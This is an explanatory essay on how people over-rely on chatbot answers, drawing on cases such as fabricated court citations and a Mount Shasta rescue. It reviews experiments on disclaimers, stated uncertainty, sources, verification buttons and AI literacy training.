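The men's hunger does not prove that Gemini's packing list was wrong for the climb they had planned, because supplies for a day's climb will run short if the trip lasts two days. The source of the eight-hour estimate is unclear. TechRadar's *Google Gemini error leaves California climbers stranded* attributes it to Gemini, while the sheriff's statement describes it only as the group's plan. The published accounts rely on what the men told officials afterwards, and they do not establish whether the men told Gemini that they were novices or whether Gemini mentioned turning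 back at noon.

Even if Gemini supplied the estimate, the men had good evidence by late morning that it was wrong. By that estimate, they should have reached the top at 11 a.m. At noon, after nine hours of climbing, they were still far below it, yet they continued for another seven hours. Nick Meyers, the mountain's lead climbing ranger, told Jefferson Public Radio (*Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue*, 2026) that the information had not been terrible, and that the men had also shown poor mountain sense and made bad decisions.

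Gemini may have influenced those decisions by making the men too confident. Meyers thought AI could have that effect on inexperienced hikers. Sheriff Jeremiah LaRue went further, saying AI can make people feel "kind of invincible", according to Complex's *Three Novice Hikers Rescued From Mount Shasta After Trusting AI*. Neither Meyers nor LaRue appears to have seen the men's conversation with Gemini. The climbers said they had relied too much on AI and too little on their own critical thinking. They were in the best position to know what had influenced them, but people who have just been rescued also have a reason to blame their tools.

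Hikers got lost on this part of Mount Shasta before they had chatbots. In November 2020, three young men left the summit at about 2:30 p.m. and realized that they would not get down before dark. MyRCNS's *Three hikers rescued after cold night lost on Mount Shasta* (2020) reports that they found what looked like a faster route through a Google search, became separated on it, and spent a freezing night out. El-Bawab's *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026) quotes the sheriff's office, which warns that people have died after wandering off the Clear Creek route into places like the Mud Creek drainage. *Outside* reports two fatal falls on that route within a month. Without Gemini, the 2026 group might have prepared better or stayed at home, but they might also have got just as lost.

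Meyers said this was the first year in which he had seen incidents involving AI, and he knew of two others. One visitor had printed a very poor AI-generated map. Another was camping in a prohibited area and said ChatGPT had told her she could. Neither visitor needed rescuing, and both incidents would probably have gone unreported if the three hikers' case had not prompted a reporter to ask.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) records such events in an online monitor. Its entry *AI-Guided Hike Leads to Rescue on Mount Shasta* (2026) says the incident "highlights harm caused by overreliance on AI-generated guidance". This conclusion is firmer than the ranger's, and the entry is labelled as AI-generated text. Researchers who count such entries are counting judgments about cause that people close to the events may dispute.

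### Invented citations in court

The chatbot's answer is missing in both of these cases. Court cases are better documented because a lawyer who copies a wrong answer into a filing leaves a permanent record of it.

The best-known example is Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls it the first high-profile instance of a lawyer citing cases that AI had made up. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, the claimant's lawyers had limited access to federal case law, so they used ChatGPT to research their reply to the airline's request to dismiss the claim. They cited at least six court decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations.

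When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. They had returned to the chatbot that made the mistake, like the participants in the study by Liu and colleagues who argued with a chatbot about its own errors. Searching for the cases in a legal database would have exposed the mistake. On June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. He found that they had acted in bad faith, largely because of what they did after the citations were challenged.

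Charlotin's database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus some in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. It had 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026. By October 10 it had 2,184, an increase of about five a day, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. Of these, 1,492 were from the United States. People representing themselves were responsible for 885 of the American cases, and lawyers for most of the rest.

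Invented citations in court filings come to light because the opposing lawyers look for weaknesses and the judge has to decide whether the arguments are sound. Both can look up a citation to see whether the case exists. In May 2026, for example, the Louisiana judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven false or misrepresented quotations while reviewing a motion. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk had already caught other invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the new version without reading it through. The judge fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion.

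Opposing lawyers and a judge can all miss a case that AI invented. The Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026) describes a dispute between former partners over Kyra, a 16-year-old Labrador. One lawyer cited two cases that AI had made up. The opposing firm did not notice and repeated them in its own filings and in a draft order, which a judge signed. An appellate judge later wrote that courts and parties must verify the citations in every order.

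Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, believes that thousands more cases may have escaped notice. His blog post *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) gives three reasons why Charlotin's database is likely to be incomplete: many invented citations go unnoticed, courts often don't mention the ones they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings are not in the main legal databases. Charlotin's database is also likely to miss subtler mistakes, because a reader can discover in a minute that a case does not exist but may need an hour to see that a chatbot has misunderstood a real one.

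### Errors that nobody reviews

Many of the people in Charlotin's database represented themselves and resemble other chatbot users. Someone without a lawyer might ask a chatbot about a dispute with a landlord and get a convincing reply that cites an invented case. A judge may find the mistake if it appears in a court filing, but nobody will examine the reply if the person decides from it that they have no claim and moves out. Self-represented people also dominate a separate Canadian count by Courtready.ca, which reached 284 decisions on November 4, 2026. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that they were involved in 83% of the decisions that the legal publisher Lexum examined. Marie-Anne Paquette, the chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court, has found that their documents are better written than before but contain more fictitious references, which courts must check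 one by one.

Because of this selection effect, a list of cases cannot show the error rate. Suppose people act on *N* answers, a share *e* of those answers contains a harmful error, and a share *s* of those errors is discovered and listed. The list will have *N* × *e* × *s* entries, and its length alone is not enough to determine *N*, *e* or *s*.

Lists of reported cases can make chatbots look far more dangerous in one field than another just because errors in that field are more likely to be listed. Suppose people file 100,000 court documents drafted with a chatbot, 2% contain an invented citation, and half of those reach a list. The list will have 1,000 entries. Suppose people also act on 10 million chatbot answers about health, again with a 2% error rate, but only one error in 100,000 reaches a list. That list will have two entries, although there are 100 times as many errors about health.

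| | Answers acted on | Harmful errors | Share recorded | Entries on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court documents | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1 in 2 | 1,000 |
| Health answers | 10,000,000 | 200,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 |

The numbers are invented, but real lists differ in much the same way. On November 25, 2026, France's medicines safety agency, the ANSM, warned about medical advice from AI. Entrevue's *Medications* (2026) reports that the agency had recorded eight cases of adverse effects since 2024, one of which put the patient in hospital. Two patients had taken too much paracetamol, and a pregnant woman had taken too much of another medicine. Eight cases are very few compared with the 300 million people worldwide who, according to OpenAI, ask ChatGPT about health each week, but the agency suspects that many incidents go unreported.

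Patients can report only the harm they recognize. Clubic's *L’ANSM alerte sur les conseils de l’IA pour doser les médicaments* describes a 2024 study in which specialists judged 15 of ChatGPT-4's answers to 100 real patients' questions to be potentially dangerous, and the patients could not tell which ones. If a parent follows a chatbot's advice and gives paracetamol an hour too early, the child will probably recover and the parent will have nothing to report. The parent may blame the fever if the child gets worse.

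Cases that become public are likely to be unusually severe or strange. In October 2026, the parents of a woman who died after a seizure-related emergency alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged her to reduce her epilepsy medication. OpenAI disputes the allegation, but IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Helped Woman Quit Seizure Medication in 25 Days* (2026) presents it as fact in its headline.

The growth of the list is ambiguous for the same reason. Vaquill AI counted 14 American cases involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. More lawyers probably used chatbots over that time, and judges learned to look for invented citations, so the rise does not mean that chatbots became 25 times as likely to invent them. Charlotin has also built a tool that checks citations automatically, and he is likely to find more cases as more people use it. The list also can't be used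 to rank chatbots by accuracy, because most of the entries for American lawyers do not name the chatbot.

### A diagnosis that doctors had missed

Chatbots have also suggested correct diagnoses that doctors had missed. In September 2023, the American television programme *Today* reported the case of Alex, a boy who had been in chronic pain for three years and had seen 17 doctors without a diagnosis that explained his symptoms. His mother entered the details of his MRI report into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which surrounding tissue holds the spinal cord in place and stretches it. She took the idea to a neurosurgeon, who saw the problem on the boy's scans and operated.

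A specialist who examined the scans confirmed this answer, which is good evidence that it was right. There is weaker evidence that ChatGPT was responsible for the diagnosis. The account of the conversation comes from the mother, just as the bromide patient's doctors had only his word for what he had read. The neurosurgeon might also have reached the diagnosis from the scans alone if the family had found that doctor earlier. The case does show how a chatbot could plausibly help, by considering all of a patient's symptoms together when each specialist has concentrated on a few.

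Success stories are also reported selectively. If the neurosurgeon had dismissed the chatbot's diagnosis, *Today* would have had no story. Nobody knows how many parents have taken such a diagnosis to a specialist and learned that it was wrong. Neither Alex's case nor the bromide case can establish how often chatbots help or harm people.

Alex's mother also had the answer checked before anyone acted on it. If it had been wrong, she would have wasted an appointment, whereas the man who ate sodium bromide had no one to catch the mistake. A suggestion that is probably wrong can still be worth having if a specialist checks it, especially after 17 doctors have failed to find a diagnosis.

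Checking answers with experts can burden those experts when many people do it at once. Tahiti Infos' *Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?* (2026) reports that calls to French poison centres have risen sharply since July 23, 2026, when Google introduced AI summaries in France. In July and August, calls rose by 22% in Toulouse, 33% in Lyon, 51% in Bordeaux and 78% in Marseille. Jérôme Langrand, who runs the Paris centre, says that at least half of callers mention consulting Google or ChatGPT. Some apologize for calling about something that seems trivial and explain that the AI frightened them and gave them the number. Callers have asked about a yogurt one day past its date and a salad with a slug in it.

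Doctors would not write a case report about the yogurt, but the head of the Marseille centre warns that longer waits on its telephone line could have serious consequences, because emergency doctors use the same line when a patient in a coma needs an antidote. The callers were right to want a second opinion, but the rule for deciding when to check includes only the user's own time, not that of the nurse who answers or the other callers waiting.

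## Experiments with warnings, sources and verification buttons

Chatbot companies could change what appears on the screen to help people catch wrong answers before they cause harm. The simplest change is a line warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. A chatbot can also mark its least certain answers, give reasons and sources, offer a button for checking, or make the user think before it shows its answer. Most experiments on these features mix right and wrong answers, so they can show whether people become better at telling them apart or just reject more of both.

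### Disclaimers

*AI talking science* (Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2026 ChatGPT carried the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." The line is the same for every answer, so a parent can't use it to judge whether a particular dose is wrong. It can help only by prompting people to look harder at every answer.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a similar line on 400 Americans recruited online. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school entrance exam and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was good about half the time. For one group, the advice ended with an instruction to verify the information and adapt it to their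 own problem.

The researchers looked only at cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer, because someone who already agrees with the advice has no decision to make. On the logic questions, participants without the disclaimer switched to the advice 66% of the time when it was right and 56% of the time when it was wrong, so they could barely tell the two apart. With the disclaimer, the rates were 71% and 44%. Bo and her coauthors divide the first rate by the second to get an "appropriate reliance ratio", which is 1 for someone who follows right and wrong advice equally often. The disclaimer raised it from 1.17 to 1.62.

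The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the jars. There the researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 400, reads that the answer is 600 and settles on 500 has a weight of 0.5. The result was the same whether the researchers counted any movement as reliance, only movement of more than half the distance, or only near-complete adoption.

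The results may differ between the tasks because the advice was easier to check in one than in the other. A logic question contains everything needed to test the advice, so participants who took the disclaimer seriously could reread the options. Many of the beans were hidden in the photographs, and the researchers had asked participants not to use outside help, so participants could verify little.

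The good result could also be due to chance. Bo and her coauthors tested three devices and calculated the ratio for each once on the logic questions and three times on the jars, which made 12 comparisons. Only one was significant (*p* = 0.04), and one false positive among 12 tests would not be surprising. The disclaimer group's final answers to the logic questions were also not significantly more accurate than those of people who saw plain advice.

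Greussing and colleagues found that a disclaimer about a chatbot's unknown data sources and possible quality problems did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. In October 2023, they asked 508 adults in Germany to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Everyone read a conversation between a user and a fictional chatbot, and some also read the disclaimer. The disclaimer's effect on trustworthiness was 0.07 on a scale (Cohen's *f*) where 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.4 large. People's general attitude to chatbots was more strongly related to trustworthiness, at 0.55.

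Many participants may not have taken in the disclaimer, since 55% failed an attention check, but excluding those who failed did not produce a significant effect either. The chatbot's information was also correct, so ignoring the warning did participants no harm, and a disclaimer that lowered their trust would have left them worse off. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the warning would have helped anyone reject a wrong answer. It also measured ratings, and people can rate a chatbot as trustworthy and still check what it tells them.

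### Highlighted words and stated doubt

A warning would be more useful if it appeared only beside doubtful answers. Language models assign a probability to each word or part of a word they produce, and software can color the improbable ones. For another of their groups, Bo and colleagues colored text strong red if its probability was below about 37%, and pink if it was between that and about 61%.

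On the logic questions, people who saw the colors followed 38% of the wrong advice, down from 56%, but only 52% of the right advice, down from 66%. The second drop was not statistically significant, but the figures suggest that people mostly became more suspicious of the advice in general. They also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the control group did.

One likely reason is that the probability of a word differs from the probability that the statement is true. A model may give "about" and "roughly" similar probabilities, then give a wrong number a high one. The colors would then draw the parent's attention to the harmless word and away from the dose. Participants knew that the colors marked uncertain text, but nobody had told them how the software chose it.

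A chatbot can also put its doubt into words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | Share relying on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
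| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People clearly notice when a chatbot says how confident it is. Even "I'm pretty sure" made them more cautious than an answer with no stated confidence. A chatbot that expressed doubt only when it was wrong could therefore prevent much overreliance. But current models express uncertainty unreliably, and a misplaced "I'm not sure" would lead people to discard a right answer.

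An experiment in September 2023 measured both effects. The researchers gave 404 American online workers eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers based on replies from Microsoft's Copilot, with links. Four of these answers were right and four were wrong. In two groups, half of the answers opened by expressing doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's unclear, but it seems..."). The researchers chose these answers at random, so participants could not use the doubt to tell which ones were wrong.

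People got 64% of the questions right when the AI's answers expressed no doubt. Doubt phrased in the first person raised this to 73%, close to the 74% that people scored without AI. Doubt phrased impersonally raised it to 68%, which was not a significant improvement.

People in the first-person group accepted 48% of wrong answers that opened with a doubt and 56% of those that did not. They accepted 89% of right answers with a doubt and 92% without one. Impersonal doubt had larger effects on individual answers, reducing acceptance of wrong ones from 67% to 52% and of right ones from 95% to 83%. First-person doubt may have done better overall because it also made people warier of answers without a doubt. They accepted 56% of the wrong ones, compared with 67% among people who never saw any doubt.

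People who saw the system express doubt in the first person were also less willing to use it. Their willingness averaged 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no doubt expressed. A company that trained its chatbot to say "I'm not sure" more often might therefore lose users to a competitor whose chatbot expressed less doubt.

### Explanations

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. In principle, this should help people reject wrong answers, because they can look for flaws in the reasoning. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested this with 308 American adults in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025).

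Participants answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
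|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw no explanation or sources. This is probably because the researchers had kept only questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, and left them more confident and satisfied. When a right answer came with nothing else, 71% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation. A parent who reads a paragraph about how ibuprofen works may likewise feel that the matter is settled, although the paragraph doesn't confirm the dose.

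Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta's answer to one question was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People still accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, which occurred in only three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions.

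Asking the chatbot to explain more or try again seems to do little good. In a smaller study, the same researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT for three questions each. Participants then tried each question again with prompts such as "Explain step by step" or "I think you are wrong. Try again". They submitted the same answer as before in 44 of 47 attempts. Their confidence rose in 19 attempts and fell in eight.

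One possible improvement is to have the model give arguments both for and against its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared this with other kinds of explanation. Participants saw eight questions from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI model's answers, half of which were correct. They were high school graduates who had some scientific knowledge but could seldom solve the problems themselves, and they earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

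| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, but the full reasoning greatly increased acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest (47.3%) when people saw no explanation.

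People shown arguments for and against an answer did best on wrong answers, but each group had only 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them. Random variation alone could easily produce a seven-point gap between groups that small. The idea is promising because it gives people a specific objection to consider. If a chatbot recommended a dose and added that the right dose depends on the child's weight, a parent who had not mentioned the weight would know what was missing.

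Participants were poor judges of which explanations worked. They rated the one-sided arguments as helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind of explanation. A second model had written these arguments after seeing the answer, so they did not record how the first model had reached it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates three qualities that people easily confuse: whether an explanation seems sensible, whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, and whether it helps the user decide. A fluent explanation can seem sensible without having either of the other qualities.

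Sun also works on explaining why a fact-checking model is uncertain. Such explanations could be more useful than just "I'm not sure". For example, a parent who learns that two sources disagree about the interval between doses knows what to look up or ask a pharmacist.

### Sources

Links to sources worked better than explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. The links increased acceptance of right answers by about six percentage points and reduced acceptance of wrong ones by ten. People also spent about 11 more seconds on a question when the answer was right and 30 more when it was wrong, probably because some of them found that the sources contradicted the wrong answer.

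Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, 45 opened links for all four of the answers that had sources, and the other 74 did so for some. Yazan and colleagues found a similar split, with checking depending more on the person than on the question. When the answer was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not open them and about 20% for those who had none. People chose whether to click, so part of the difference may come from clickers being more careful in general. Nearly two-thirds of the clickers still accepted the wrong answer.

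These sources were unusually good. The researchers took them from an AI search engine and found that all were real, relevant and generally accurate. Links in everyday chats can be broken or fail to support the answer, and people who don't open them can't tell. Sources made people more confident even when the answer was wrong (an average of 5.43 out of 7, versus 4.92 without sources), so bad links could make a wrong answer look well supported.

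People may also believe they have read sources that they never opened. In the 2023 experiment on medical questions, participants said they had based their answer on reading the linked pages themselves for 64% to 72% of questions, depending on the group, but they had clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. One participant said a link's title was enough if it matched the AI's answer. This gap is further evidence that surveys overstate how often people check.

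Whether a chatbot should show sources alone or add an explanation depends on how accurate it is. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw sources alone, but they accepted more right answers when they also saw an explanation. Based on the acceptance rates, sources alone lead to more correct decisions if the chatbot is right less than about 57% of the time, and the combination does better above that. If 97% of answers were right, people would decide correctly about 78% of the time with both and 72% with sources alone. Kim and colleagues make the same point without the calculation. Someone designing a chatbot for medicine doses might still prefer sources alone, because accepting a wrong dose is worse than looking up a right one again.

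### Verification buttons

A button requires more of the user than a link, because it presents checking as a separate step. Liao and Sundar tested buttons in an experiment with 477 people, reported in *Chat but Verify*. McVerry (2026) describes the procedure in a Penn State University news release, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each chose one prompt from a list and received false information in reply, in one case the claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer.

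The researchers varied two things, producing eight groups. The assistant's style was either highly conversational or less so, and its reply came with one of four checking options:

- no means of verification
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that users could click to see whether evidence supported the reply
- the same kind of button, which users had to click before continuing

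People found the false information more credible when the assistant was highly conversational. The warning icon alone did not reduce their trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Those people were also less likely to believe the false claims. When clicking was optional, nearly half of the participants clicked, whereas Google users opened a source in an AI summary on only 1% of visits. Participants had only one reply to consider and thought they were testing a product, which may explain much of the difference.

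People who click the optional button may already doubt the answer, so comparing them with people who don't click it could exaggerate its effect. The compulsory button avoids this problem because the researchers randomly chose who had to click it. It is also a form of cognitive forcing, while the optional button is a nudge.

Every reply in the experiment was false, so participants could err only by accepting a wrong answer. A low rating could come from someone who used the evidence to see that ginger does not cure cancer, or from someone who took the button as a sign that the assistant was unreliable and doubted everything it said. The second person would also reject correct answers, but the experiment included none. In an earlier conference abstract, Liao and Sundar report that clicking also weakened people's favorable beliefs about machines in general. This could reflect either better judgment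 or general distrust.

A button's usefulness also depends on the quality of the evidence behind it. Software that checks replies would miss some errors and flag some right answers. If it could reliably identify false replies, the company could correct them before anyone read them, and users would not need the button. A button that wrongly confirmed a dose would be worse than none, because the parent would think they had checked it. A button that opened NICE's own page would avoid this risk, but the parent would have to read the page and compare it with the reply.

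### Answering first, waiting and working it out

Cognitive forcing requires the most effort from the user. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos brought the idea from medicine to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In an experiment with 199 people, an AI system suggested ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some participants had to choose a swap before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These steps reduced overreliance more than showing the suggestion with an explanation did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced it most, and those who enjoy mental effort benefited more than others.

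Bo and colleagues tested a type of chatbot response they call an implicit answer. On the logic questions, GPT-4o argued for one of the options without saying which. In the jar task, it described every step of the calculation except the last, so participants had to do the arithmetic themselves to learn the advised number.

On the logic questions, people followed 37% of wrong advice in this form, down from 56%, and 58% of right advice, down from 66%, though the second drop was not significant. On the jars, the share of people who moved at all towards harmful advice fell from 85% to 57%, and the share who moved towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%. Some participants probably decided that working out the number was not worth the trouble and kept their first guess.

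The implicit answer slowed people the most of the three devices. Bo and her coauthors divided the time people spent on the advice by the time they had spent answering alone. On the jars, the implicit answer nearly doubled this ratio, highlighting increased it by less, and the disclaimer hardly changed it. More time did not bring better judgment, since only the disclaimer significantly improved the appropriate reliance ratio. People also found the advice less helpful when any of the three devices was used.

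All participants, including those shown plain advice, had to answer each question before reading the advice. Answering first is itself a form of cognitive forcing, and because everyone did it, the experiment can measure only the effect of adding other devices, not how much answering first helped. The researchers chose this design partly because showing advice immediately can produce artificially high overreliance among people with little interest in the task. Many chatbot users see the answer immediately, so their overreliance may be higher than in this experiment.

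Answering first is also less useful for questions of fact. Someone who has worked through a logic puzzle can compare their reasoning with the chatbot's. But a parent who doesn't know how long to wait between doses of a medicine can only guess, and comparing that guess with the chatbot's answer doesn't show whether either is right. The parent would do better to spend the same half minute reading the packet.

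### Better judgment or more rejection

Suppose an intervention changes the share of right answers that people accept by *a* percentage points, and the share of wrong answers they accept by *b* points. If a share *p* of the chatbot's answers is right, the intervention increases the number of correct decisions when *pa* is greater than (1 − *p*)*b*. The table shows this comparison for the experiments that included both right and wrong answers. For the interventions that Bo and her coauthors tested, it uses the results from the logic questions.

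| Device | Change for right answers (*a*) | Change for wrong answers (*b*) | More correct decisions if the chatbot is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | +5 | −12 | at any rate |
| Highlighted words | −14 | −18 | less than 56% of the time |
| "I'm not sure, but..." | −3 | −8 | less than 74% of the time |
| "It's unclear, but..." | −12 | −15 | less than 57% of the time |
| Explanation | +11 | +5 | more than 29% of the time |
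| Arguments for and against | +7 | −7 | at any rate |
| Sources | +6 | −10 | at any rate |
| Implicit answer | −8 | −19 | less than 70% of the time |

Highlighting, stated doubt and implicit answers helped in experiments where about half of the answers were wrong. With a chatbot that is right 97% of the time, each would cause more mistakes than it prevented, unless people behaved very differently from those in the experiments. At that accuracy, they would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did roughly 12 to 25 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may well be true for questions about a child's medicine, but not for questions about museum opening hours.

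Sources and two-sided arguments seem to have helped with both kinds of answer because they gave people something to judge the answer by. A colored word or a random "I'm not sure" gives people a reason to doubt an answer but no way to check it. The disclaimer fits this pattern less well, since it helped on the logic questions without containing any evidence about the answer. It may have worked there because people could find the evidence by rereading the questions. It failed on the jars, where rereading could not give them that evidence.

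Several of the changes in the table are small enough to be due to chance, and the experiments used different questions, so the table cannot rank the devices precisely. The experiment on stated doubt also added it to answers at random. A model that expressed doubt mostly when it was wrong could reduce overreliance without leading people to reject many right answers.

### Warnings that people stop noticing

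Someone who uses a chatbot every day may see the same disclaimer thousands of times. Bo and colleagues warn that its effect may not last, because people learn to ignore repeated false alarms, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Their participants saw the disclaimer four times in about ten minutes. None of the other experiments followed people for weeks either, so they did not measure how quickly the effect fades or whether it disappears.

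There is only indirect evidence on whether people respond less to disclaimers as they get used to them. In the sunscreen experiment, the disclaimer had no significant effect on trust even the first time people saw it, perhaps because they were already used to ignoring such labels. Bo and her coauthors found that people who used chatbots often rated the advice more favorably, but did not rely on it more or less than others. This offers little support for the idea that experience makes people careless. But the study did not test whether regular users respond less to a disclaimer, and they may differ from other people in many ways.

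Alarm fatigue is a reasonable response to a warning that is nearly always unnecessary. If 97% of a chatbot's answers are right, a disclaimer on every answer is a false alarm 97% of the time. Bo and her coauthors suggest showing disclaimers only when errors are especially likely, or varying how they appear in the conversation to make them less repetitive.

Suppose 3 of every 100 answers are wrong, and software flags 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. It would flag between six and seven answers in every 100, and about 27% of those would be wrong. A user would see a warning on about one answer in 15 and have good reason to take it seriously. But about 1.2 wrong answers in every 100 would carry no warning, and a parent who had come to rely on the warnings might be less likely to check a dose that appeared without one.

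## Experiments that teach people to check

Someone who has learned to check answers could do so with any chatbot, whereas a disclaimer or a verification button helps only the users of the chatbot that displays it. AI literacy training aims to teach this skill, and researchers have begun to test such training in schools. Good training would make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The skill would also have to last and carry over to questions the lesson did not cover.

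### Reading about ChatGPT for four minutes

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested training that consisted only of reading a text. Of 36 students in their final year at Estonian high schools, 19 were randomly assigned to read about how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only the text's general introduction. The full text took an average of 4.3 minutes to read, and the introduction took 0.9.

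The students then attempted eight math puzzles written for children about five years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for four. Students could use that answer or choose from four others.

| | Read the full text | Read only the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right answers ignored | 36.8% | 19.1% |

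Overall, students accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers, some of which contained obvious absurdities. In a puzzle about weighing objects, ChatGPT's working gave one object a weight of minus 200 grams, but 19 of the 36 students still used its answer.

The full text did not make students significantly less likely to accept wrong answers, but it made them significantly more likely to reject right ones. Students who read it made the correct choice about whether to accept ChatGPT's answer 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the others. At these rates, the text would improve decisions only if the chatbot were right less than about 29% of the time. Payment and feedback worked better in Shaw and Nave's experiment, where people rejected more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

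The paper's data don't support a conclusion as firm as its title. With so few students, the results are compatible with a true effect on wrong answers from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who had rushed through the full text, which may have made that group more diligent than the other. They cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance, so short texts may sometimes work.

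The students who read the full text reported learning more than the others about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limitations, possibly because they already knew that it makes mistakes. When students rejected a wrong answer, they usually did not choose the right one instead, doing so in only 22 of 69 cases.

### Practicing for two hours

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a longer and more active lesson with 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Of these, 76 attended a two-hour workshop, where they learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong, and discussed faulty answers as a class. Then, in small groups, they received a goal and a first prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the reply, and, if necessary,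 revised the prompt or asked a further question.

Two days later, these pupils and 40 others who had not attended the workshop each worked on six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the researchers had secretly left important information out of half of the prompts so that the chatbot would probably give a vague or incomplete reply.

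| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score on the problems, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop group accepted significantly fewer incomplete prompts. It also accepted slightly fewer complete ones, but that drop could easily be chance. The two drops did not differ significantly, so the workshop may partly have made pupils readier to reject any prompt. Untrained pupils tended to write worse answers after replacing a complete prompt, but trained pupils did not. Trained pupils were also better at recognizing which of the chatbot's replies were inadequate.

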